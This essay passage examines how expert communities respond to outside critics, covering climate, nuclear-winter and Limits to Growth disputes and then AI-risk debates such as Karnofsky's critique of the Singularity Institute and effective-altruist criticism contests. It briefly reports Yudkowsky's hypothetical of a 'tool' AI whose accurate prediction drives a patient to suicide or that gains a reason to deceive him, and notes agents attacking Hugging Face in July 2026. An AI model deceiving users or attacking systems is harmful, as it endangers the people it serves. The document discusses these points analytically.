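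On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared replies that won the award with similar replies that didn't. The winning replies contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", and more words that the original poster hadn't used, which suggests they introduced new points. Challengers who went a few rounds with the poster succeeded more often, but after five rounds they had almost no chance. These are correlations among people who had asked to have their minds changed, so they may not hold for people who hadn't.

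Conceding points can also make a criticism less persuasive. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath its own arguments, more people moved away from its conclusion than towards it. A critic who lists the best replies to an objection may see the same result, at least with readers new to the subject. The critic should still list them, since readers who later meet those replies elsewhere may wonder why they were missing. Answering each reply immediately would probably help, though AI Impacts didn't test that.

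Attacking people instead of arguments is very tempting because it works. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, presented students and other adults with scientific claims and criticisms of the claims or of the scientists behind them. An alleged conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as an attack on the evidence or an allegation of fraud did. Remarks about a scientist's education or sloppiness had little effect.

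The participants couldn't check the research themselves, so a conflict of interest was a fair reason to rely less on the scientist's word. But a critic who says that AI companies profit from talk of extinction can expect to persuade many people without addressing the argument.

What persuades also depends on the audience. Judging by the small group that Gates and Burns studied, machine-learning researchers want technical detail, evidence from real systems and an author they recognise as a colleague. Members of the public respond to things they already worry about. One essay for both audiences will probably bore the public or annoy the researchers, so it may be better to write two that make the same claims.

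Committed proponents are a third audience, and the hardest to persuade. The Harvard talk hardly changed the views of people who already knew the argument, and sceptics and worried participants barely converged during the Forecasting Research Institute's long exchange. But most of these studies recorded only an overall estimate, which can stay the same while the reasons behind it change. An experimenter could learn more by randomly assigning proponents to receive one of two criticisms, one aimed at a single premise and the other at their motives, and asking them for the probability of each premise before and after.

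## How expert communities have treated outside critics of risk claims

An expert community can respond to a critic by correcting a figure, rebuilding a model or rewriting its rules, even if few of its members change their overall view of the risk. These changes leave a public record. For some older warnings of catastrophe, decades of later evidence also help show whether the critics were right.

### Longino's four conditions

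Scientists need background assumptions to connect their data to a theory, and a group whose members all share an assumption may never notice it. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino (1996) concludes that objectivity depends on criticism from people with different points of view. She sets four conditions a community must meet for such criticism to work.

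| Condition | What Longino asks for | A question to ask of a real community |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Recognised public forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions | Where could a critic publish an objection so that the people it concerns would read it? |
| Uptake | Beliefs and theories that change over time in response to criticism | What has the community changed in the past ten years because of a critic? |
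| Shared standards | Public standards for judging theories and objections | What result would both sides accept as showing that the claim is wrong? |
| Tempered equality of authority | Consensus that comes from discussion among all relevant perspectives, without exclusion or the use of power | Who knows something relevant but has had no say? |

Uptake means a visible change in a community's claims, models or practices in response to criticism, so a polite reply doesn't count. A community needn't accept every criticism, since some critics are wrong, and Longino asks only for change over time. Lee and Schunn also count new data and new arguments as signs of responsiveness, which seems reasonable because a good experiment may be the best answer to a mistaken objection. But a community that has answered hundreds of objections without changing anything is either exceptionally good at its work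 or ignoring its critics.

Shared standards require a community to consider criticism that bears on its goals, but let it ignore the rest. A group whose stated goal is to calculate the effects of a disaster could therefore dismiss anyone who asks whether the disaster is likely enough to be worth the effort. Longino partly closes this loophole by allowing outsiders to apply and criticise the standards.

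Longino doesn't think everyone deserves equal authority on every subject, whatever their training. Rolin (2021) lists the four norms as they appear in Longino's later book *The Fate of Knowledge*, where equality of authority has become "tempered". It is hard to know how much to temper it, and a doctorate in the right subject is a crude measure.

### What an outsider can judge

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans suggest a better measure in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as fluently as the people who do it. Outsiders acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long period. Reading isn't enough, because a reader can't tell from the journals which papers specialists stopped believing years ago.

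Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s without doing any of their physics. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same seven questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins.

An outsider this fluent can tell a live dispute from a settled one and notice when specialists defend an assumption only out of habit. Collins and Evans give the example of American AIDS activists, who learned enough about clinical trials to argue with researchers over their design and got some of the designs changed. But fluency doesn't make an outsider right, since the specialists may all be wrong. In the years it takes to become fluent, an outsider may also come to share the assumptions that Longino wants outsiders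 to question.

Critics may not need to know a whole field if their objection is about something they already know how to do. For example, a statistician with no training in glaciology can still find a mistake in a glaciologist's averages.

### How believers protect a claim

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, uses an account he developed with the philosopher Johan Braeckman to explain how people can reply to criticism for decades without changing anything. In this account, an immunising strategy is an argument that people bring in from outside a belief system to protect it from evidence or criticism. If the protection is part of the belief system, Boudry calls it an epistemic defence mechanism. He admits that the two are hard to separate, because an outside argument that believers use often enough can become part of the belief system.

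One common strategy is to weaken a claim after it fails. Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted that Christ would visibly return in 1874. When he did not, they decided that he had come back as an invisible spirit. Another strategy is to infer a hidden cause from the result it is meant to explain. A water diviner left his failures out of his score because, he said, his powers obviously weren't working then. Some parapsychologists excuse failures by suggesting that sceptical observers give off an influence that suppresses psychic powers.

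Believers can also reject the test. Some alternative therapists claim that every patient is unique, which would make it pointless to compare groups of patients in a trial. Conspiracy theorists can fit almost any evidence into their theory, since they take a lack of proof to show how good the cover-up is. Freud similarly attributed objections to psychoanalysis to the critics' repressed wishes.

Boudry takes his examples mostly from pseudoscience, cults and magic, so we can't infer much from them about how often respectable scientists do the same. He also accepts that scientists properly protect their central claims by adjusting less important ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that another planet was pulling on it. That might have been an excuse, but they could use it to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Similarly,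 if someone says that food imports have delayed the famine she predicted, she should be able to say which countries would go hungry without them.

### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

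Azoulay and colleagues defined these stars' subfields by starting from the articles each star had published as senior author in the last five years of life. They then used an algorithm to find related articles from the titles, abstracts and keywords. They compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. They estimated the effect of a death as the change in a subfield's output afterwards, minus the change in the matched subfields over the same period.

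Articles by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The extra articles were also unusually influential.

| Long-run citation rank among all articles of the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
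| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

(The first three changes are small enough to be chance.)

Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's old rivals. Few stars had been in a position to shut these newcomers out. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In support, they found that articles by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but only by about 4% after the death of one with fewer. They note that this comparison shows a correlation, while the main result is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

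If they are right, a field can fall short of tempered equality even though nobody deliberately excludes anyone. A critic who checks only whether journals reject outsiders will miss those who never submit anything.

The newcomers weren't necessarily critics, though. Their work drew on newer and more distant research but didn't generally overturn what the subfield had believed. Earlier studies also found little support for Planck's claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, because biomedical research divides into many small communities.

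### Can dissent do harm?

Longino's conditions favour more criticism, but answering it takes time that researchers could spend on other work. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent slows science, either by forcing scientists to answer endless poor objections or by making them afraid to state their conclusions firmly.

Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that showed Northern Hemisphere temperatures changing little for centuries and then rising steeply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued in 2003 and 2005 that the shape came from bad data and a poor statistical method. Biddle and Leuschner regard both criticisms as deeply flawed. But after the *Wall Street Journal* took up the story, Congressman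 Joe Barton sent Mann a letter demanding his computer code, his funding sources and a detailed account of his work. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost research time.

Harmful dissent is hard to identify by its motive. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes regulation, once offered scientists $10,000 for work that contradicted a major climate report. Biddle and Leuschner think something was wrong with the offer, but they don't think that seeking a particular result or serving an interest is enough to make it wrong. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and the desire for fame or money can usefully spread them across different lines of research. Dissent by scientists with no interest at all in the truth is probably harmful, but it is very hard to prove that a given scientist has none.

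They propose four conditions instead, which concern the risk of error. A producer risk is the risk of restricting something harmless, while a public risk is the risk of leaving something dangerous alone. Dissent from a hypothesis does harm to science if all four conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
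3. The dissenters refuse to tolerate producer risks, at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that no test of this sort reliably identifies bad dissent. People disagree about which consequences are severe and who should bear which risks, so whether a critic counts as harmful may depend on the critic's values. Attempts to discredit bad dissenters can also frighten off good ones. They think the public's reluctance to act on science often comes from distrust of scientists or disagreement about values, and that scientists would do better to earn trust than to fight dissent.

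*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) makes a different objection, that neither an outside agenda nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for dissent to damage science. On this view, the damage comes from skewed research that reaches a wide public. The false claim that vaccines cause autism supports part of this objection. The claim did enormous damage, but the people who spread it were intolerant of risks to the public, so it fails the third of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. This doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claim only that their conditions are jointly sufficient, not that they cover every harmful case. But it suggests that they based their account too closely on industry-funded doubt.

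The hockey stick case is also less clear-cut than they suggest. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed with McIntyre and McKitrick that Mann's statistical method tended to bias the shape of the graph, but found that this made little difference to the result. The critics were wrong about the importance of the bias, but a rule that dismissed them as harmful would also have dismissed their correct technical point.

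Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, grants that people may wrongly disqualify dissenters, but defends exposing manufactured dissent. Such exposure seems hard to object to, because revealing who paid for a study doesn't stop anyone from reading it. Barton's letter was harmful because a politician used an objection to threaten a scientist. A community can oppose threats like that and still answer the objection, ideally once and in public, so that it can refer the next person who raises it to that answer.

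### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity. In the model's standard run, industry collapsed because resources became scarce. When they doubled the assumed resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

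A team at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 with *Models of Doom*. They reran the model and found that fairly modest yearly improvements in finding resources, recycling them and controlling pollution could put off the collapse indefinitely. The American edition included an answer from the MIT authors, who attributed much of the disagreement to different ideas of humanity's place in nature.

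The economist William Nordhaus attacked Jay Forrester's earlier model, from which World3 had developed. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), he complained that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from real data, and showed that it behaved very differently if technology improved or people could substitute one resource for another. Forrester and two colleagues replied in another journal that Nordhaus had compared one component of the model's birth rate with data on the whole birth rate, and that the complete model fitted those data well. They seem to have been right about this, but matching a few trends after the fact is a weak answer to the charge that the modellers had guessed most of their numbers.

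The MIT authors published updates in 1992 and 2004. They made modest changes to the model and kept its main conclusion, adding that humanity had already gone beyond sustainable limits. So they replied to their critics but accepted little of the criticism.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. The 1992 date for the end of oil, which sceptics often cite as the book's prediction, comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. The same table gave oil 50 years if there were five times as much of it. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the standard run with what had happened since 1970 and found a fairly good match. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found a closer match with scenarios that assumed more resources or faster technological progress. But the scenarios had barely diverged by then, so a good match is poor evidence that a collapse is coming. The critics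 were right that the result depended heavily on pessimistic assumptions about technology, but nobody yet knows whether those assumptions will prove too pessimistic for the rest of this century.

### Nuclear winter

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, an American Sunday magazine, that a nuclear war could freeze the Earth. He and four colleagues did not publish the paper behind this claim until December, in *Science*. They had calculated that smoke from a large war could cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures down to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming effect of the oceans.

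Several critics of the nuclear winter calculation had a professional stake in nuclear weapons. One was Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and stressed how uncertain the calculation was. The most effective criticism came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers from outside Sagan's team. Their three-dimensional model, which included winds and oceans, produced much less cooling. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly small probability, though the cooling could still do serious damage to harvests.

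In January 1990 the original five authors published a revision in *Science*. Using three-dimensional models, they now expected midsummer cooling over land to average 10 to 20°C in northern mid-latitudes, and to reach 35°C in places. The 1983 figures had implied an average fall of about 30 to 40°C. They fairly presented the paper as confirming the basic physics, but they had also accepted much of the criticism.

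The next test came a year later, when oil wells burned in Kuwait. Some of the authors had warned that the smoke might cool South Asia and damage its harvests. The smoke stayed too low to spread far enough or last long enough to do that, and its effects were mostly regional.

The estimates rose again in 2007, when the climate scientist Alan Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model and found that smoke from a large nuclear war would stay aloft for years and cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8°C. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a regional war would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed. Thompson and Schneider had rebutted the original figure but hadn't shown that nuclear winter was impossible, and the amount of soot that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere is still in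 dispute.

### Berkeley Earth

By 2009 the three best-known records of global temperature, kept by groups in the United States and Britain, all showed clear warming. Critics suspected that badly placed thermometers, growing cities and selective use of weather stations had exaggerated the warming. These suspicions were reasonable to check, but the University of East Anglia, which helped to produce the British record, had resisted requests for its data. Phil Jones, who led the work there, had asked one critic why he should share the data with someone whose aim was to find something wrong.

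Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been impressed by McIntyre and McKitrick's attack on the hockey stick and also had doubts about the temperature record. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to check the record. Their funders included a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company had large interests in fossil fuels. The team used about 39,000 weather stations, far more than the existing groups did, and a new statistical method that could use short and broken records.

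In October 2011 the team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the existing records. Poorly placed stations showed much the same trend as well-placed ones, and the growth of cities had almost no effect on the global average. In 2012 Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. He based this on how well the temperature curve fitted carbon dioxide levels and volcanic eruptions, which is much weaker evidence than his team had for the warming itself.

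Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organised a survey of American weather stations, had promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found. When the results came out, he rejected them, objecting that the team had publicised them before peer review and had analysed the wrong period. The first complaint was accurate, but his promise had included no such conditions, so his objections look like one of Boudry's immunising strategies.

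The community had no reason to change its claim about warming, because the check had confirmed it, but it did change in other ways. East Anglia released nearly all of its station data in 2011, under pressure from information requests and an official inquiry rather than from Muller. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, included among its main temperature data sets the Berkeley Earth record that Muller, originally a doubter, had helped produce.

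### The Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if they kept shrinking at the same rate. It cited a report by the campaigning organisation WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Some of the wording may have come from a Russian study that gave 2350 as the date by which the world's glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink by about four fifths.

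The IPCC could have caught this error during review. One reviewer pointed to research on growing glaciers in the region, and the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, but the date stayed in. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist working on another part of the same assessment, later said he had warned colleagues about the error before publication.

In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper by the geologist Vijay Kumar Raina, who found no sign that Himalayan glaciers were about to vanish. The IPCC had reported that they were very likely to disappear by 2035, and its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Meanwhile Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, was tracing the 2035 date back through its sources. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

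The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had worked well overall, but it wanted review editors to make sure that authors actually addressed comments. It also recommended clearer rules on unpublished sources, a conflict-of-interest policy and more consistent language about uncertainty. Over the next two years the IPCC adopted most of these recommendations and created a formal procedure for correcting errors.

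Raina was right about 2035, but he had also doubted that global warming explained the glaciers' retreat, and later research contradicted him on that. A large regional assessment in 2019 projected that the Hindu Kush and Himalaya would lose about a third of their glacier ice by 2100 even if global warming stopped at 1.5°C, and about two thirds if emissions stayed high.

### The four cases by Longino's conditions

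| | Venues | Uptake | Shared standards | Tempered equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | Good: critics and authors answered each other in print | Little: small changes to the model | Poor: no agreement on what a model had to show | Mixed: each side doubted that the other understood the subject |
| Nuclear winter | Good: journals and official reviews | Substantial: a much smaller estimate after six years | Good: the same physics and better models | Good for climate modellers, less clear for others |
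| Berkeley Earth | Poor at first, because critics couldn't get all the data | New data and a new method, with the main claim unchanged | Good: both sides accepted thermometer records | Earned: Muller's results won him a hearing |
| Himalayan glaciers | Good on paper, but authors left comments unanswered | Substantial: a correction, then new rules | Good: everyone agreed that a date needs a source | Poor at first: the chairman insulted a critic |

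Shared standards seem to have mattered most in whether criticism settled a dispute. Sagan's team and their critics agreed that a model with winds and oceans was better than one without, so a better model could change both sides' minds. The IPCC couldn't defend its 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers once Cogley had shown where it came from. Forrester and Nordhaus disagreed about what made a model acceptable. Nordhaus wanted every relationship in it to come from data, while Forrester thought a plausible guess was better than leaving an important relationship out, so further exchanges probably wouldn't have settled their dispute.

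Good venues for criticism didn't guarantee that experts would take it into account. The critics of *The Limits to Growth* had plenty of room to publish. The IPCC had a formal review with thousands of comments, but nobody had the job of checking that authors had dealt with them. An outsider assessing a community might therefore learn more from tracing what happened to ten objections than from reading its policy on criticism.

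Four famous cases can't show how often communities treat critics well. They probably overstate how often criticism has an effect, because cases become famous partly when the criticism leads to something. A critic who was right but ignored may have left no record. The critics here also had unusual advantages. Muller was a professor with wealthy backers, and Thompson and Schneider had one of the best climate models in the world.

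These critics also did a lot of work. Muller's team rebuilt the temperature record, Thompson and Schneider ran a better model, and Cogley traced a footnote back to its source. Each gave the community something it could check by its own methods. The Sussex team did too when they reran World3, but their runs only showed what would happen if technology kept improving, and nobody could check whether it would.

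## How AI risk researchers have answered their critics

Critics of the AI risk argument have had no dataset like the temperature record to rebuild, and few citations worth tracing. But most of their exchanges with proponents took place in public and online, so anyone can look up what the critics said, what proponents replied and whether anything changed.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

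In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar. People kept asking him about the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the small charity where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on making future AI safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why he didn't recommend donating to it.

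The institute wanted a theory of how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory. The institute itself said a small mistake would be fatal, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

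He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows you the best one, but you do the driving. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Since nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool, he expected advanced AI to work that way too, and thought it might even help people solve the safety problem. The institute seemed to assume, without argument, that advanced AI would be an agent.

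His last main objection was that the institute's work would matter only if AI arrived in one rather specific way. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Few impressive people had endorsed its arguments, it avoided tests of its own competence, and its staff thought themselves unusually rational but had achieved little to support that belief. It had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of a year's budget.

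Karnofsky showed a draft of his critique to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words. Muehlhauser replied in 13,940 words. He agreed that most of the complaints about past management were correct, and said the institute had never clearly answered the others in writing. According to the profile *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most upvoted article yet on LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum.

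Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that a tool sounds safe only when described in English, because someone still has to specify what counts as a good answer. In his example, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, and the tool is built to give accurate predictions that lead to that result. It might reply that he will certainly die soon. If he then kills himself in despair, the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. Requiring the answer to please the patient would create a reason to deceive him. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need much the same safety specialists as an agent.

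He also denied that tools are the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy shares faster than anybody could approve the purchase. To explain why the institute had said nothing about tools, he listed a dozen or so scientists and writers who had thought about dangerous AI without concluding that tools were the obvious solution. Several each had a different solution they considered obvious, and the institute couldn't answer every one.

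Muehlhauser answered the remaining points in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He said the institute wasn't relying on one scenario for how AI would arrive, because part of its experts' job would be to work out which research was likely to stay relevant. One reader showed the reply to a group of sceptics, one of whom summed it up as an admission that the institute was bad but would improve.

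Both sides now look partly right. The first widely used chatbots were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to Yudkowsky's agents, since they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But Muehlhauser had warned that agents would be so useful that someone would build them. Companies soon turned their chatbots into agents, and agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the institute changed, and what Karnofsky did

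Muehlhauser posted a list of nearly twenty improvements underneath the critique. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and three or four people watching its bank accounts. He admitted that much of this came directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

The critique can't have caused the changes on the list, because it appeared in May 2012 and the list covers changes since September 2011. Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints in a 2011 interview with the institute, which may have helped.

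The institute's later changes matched the critique more closely. Karnofsky had complained that the staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. By early 2013 the institute had sold its annual conference, handed the training to a separate charity and renamed itself, though it was already separating out the training when he wrote. He kept asking questions. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from that October, shows him going through who at the institute was doing what.

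Karnofsky changed his mind more than the institute did. In 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, he published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he assumed that if computer scientists didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they must know of strong objections to them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he heard more about what AI researchers thought and got the impression that most of them were simply not interested.

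Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it was a clearer version of what the institute had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that the subject had no clear experts and that nobody had obviously thought harder about it than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

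In fairness, he had said in 2012 that better endorsements might change his mind, but some of his reasons for changing it are better than others. Finding no hidden objections removed his old reason for doubt but didn't show that the risk argument was sound. He also trusted the tool argument less because no AI researcher was using it, which is weak evidence, since he had just decided that most of them had never thought about the subject. His strongest reason was that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, was making agents look easier to build than tools.

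Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research, whose technical quality it found hard to judge. So by then Karnofsky had accepted that MIRI's problem was worth working on, but not MIRI's approach to it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a further $3.75 million over three years.

He may not have been much of an outsider, and a stranger who posted the same arguments might have received a much shorter reply. The nine people he thanked for reading his draft included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, Nick Beckstead, who later handled the $3.75 million grant, and Cari Tuna, whose fortune paid for much of Open Philanthropy's work. He had also been discussing the institute's ideas with its supporters since 2007.

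### "Democratising Risk"

Nine years later, two younger researchers criticised the whole field and had a much worse experience. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Both were critics from within the field, though not from its mainstream.

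Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines the study of extinction with a particular idea of a good future, in which humanity develops very advanced technology and spreads through space. If an existential catastrophe means losing that future, a stable and contented society that never leaves Earth could count as one. Most people have never agreed to that definition. Cremer and Kemp also feared that such enormous stakes could be used to justify dangerous emergency measures. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, borrow more from ordinary risk assessment, and give the public a say in what to do.

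This objection would apply even if every probability in the field were correct, because it concerns what researchers count as a catastrophe and who gets to decide. It therefore gives no reason to revise any of Carlsmith's first five premises. It does bear on his sixth, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, and on how governments should respond.

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA is short for effective altruism). She wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish. By her account, some senior scholars told them that the field welcomed criticism and that no techno-utopian approach existed, then tried to stop the paper, mostly because they feared it would offend the field's funders.

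Funders answered in the comments. Beckstead wrote that he wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone when making funding decisions. Karnofsky agreed, and said that he was glad they had published and that whoever had warned them about upset funders had not been speaking for Open Philanthropy. Other readers criticized the paper itself for lumping together writers who disagree with each other. Defenders of effective altruism have also asked for other examples of critics who suffered serious consequences, but few people have come forward under their own names.

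Cremer named none of the scholars, so outsiders can't check her story, though a critic who feared for her career had good reason not to name them. Her story and the funders' can both be true. Funders can be relaxed about criticism while the people who depend on their money are not, particularly if there are only a few funders. Azoulay and colleagues found something similar in biomedicine, where newcomers seemed to avoid a famous scientist's subject without anyone turning them away. The funders' assurances were worth making, but they came after publication, too late to help people who had already decided not to write.

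It is hard to find any sign that anyone acted on the paper. With comments from Kemp, Cremer drew up a list of reforms for effective altruist institutions, separating those she was sure of from those that needed more study. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) returned to her criticisms two months later. Effective altruist organisations tightened their governance afterwards, but a fraud of that size would have made them do so even without the criticism.

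### Paying for criticism

An obvious way to get more criticism is to buy it. Effective altruists held or announced three contests in 2022 and 2023.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | $120,000 paid | 341 | 31 winners |
| Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | Up to $1.5 million for one entry | Never judged | The fund collapsed with FTX |
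| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 paid | 135 | Six winners |

The 2022 criticism contest covered all of effective altruism, and most of its entries had little to do with AI. The top prizes went to Alex Bates, for work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, and to Jennifer Lin, for a review of a well-known forecast that uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

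The Future Fund, which gave away FTX money, published its own probabilities and offered to pay people who changed them. It estimated that if people built human-level AI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would end or drastically curtail humanity's future. An entry that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Smaller prizes started at $15,000, and some were for work that an independent panel of superforecasters found informative. The fund's staff resigned in November 2022, before the deadline, so nobody found out how well the contest would have worked.

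That was a pity, because the design committed the fund in advance to saying how much it had changed its mind. It also created an odd incentive, since the largest prizes depended on the fund admitting that it had been badly wrong.

Open Philanthropy's contest the next year was more conventional, with six fixed prizes. In one of the two top entries, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates. If people expected to be either very rich or dead in twenty years, they would have little reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer high long-term rates to attract their money. Long-term rates were low, which suggests that investors expected neither outcome soon. In the other top entry, Quintin Pope attacked an analogy between AI training and human evolution that proponents of AI risk arguments often use.

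Bates won again, with an entry that returned to Carlsmith's six premises. People disagree about each premise, and Bates argued that once you allow for the full range of their answers, most of the resulting possibilities have a low risk. But he summarised the range with a geometric mean, and readers objected. With invented numbers, suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The geometric mean is

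$$\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.002} = 0.02,$$

or 2%. But the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 10.1%. It is true, and worth knowing, that we may well live in a safe world. It doesn't make the overall risk 2%.

When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its essay contest, it said the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and it did not report any change in its own estimates. The essays may have changed somebody's mind privately, but outsiders can't tell. That is disappointing, because the purpose of the contest was to find considerations that might alter the funder's views.

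The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made the main objection to such prizes in 2022. He argued that the first contest asked for criticism that would help effective altruists do better by their own standards, and so discouraged anyone who rejected those standards. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, worried instead that people enjoy sweeping criticism of their own group, because they can agree with it without having to do anything, and get angry only when a critic targets something specific.

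The results don't bear out Alexander's worry, since the top prizes in 2022 went to detailed work on particular models. Mowshowitz's objection needs refining, because the judges didn't simply reward agreement with their conclusions. Open Philanthropy was investing heavily in AI safety, and it still gave prizes to essays that, if right, meant the danger was smaller or more remote. But the winners all argued the way the sponsor does, with probabilities, forecasts and technical claims about AI training. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who decides what counts as a catastrophe would have had little chance under those rules, however well written.

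### A curve in AI 2027

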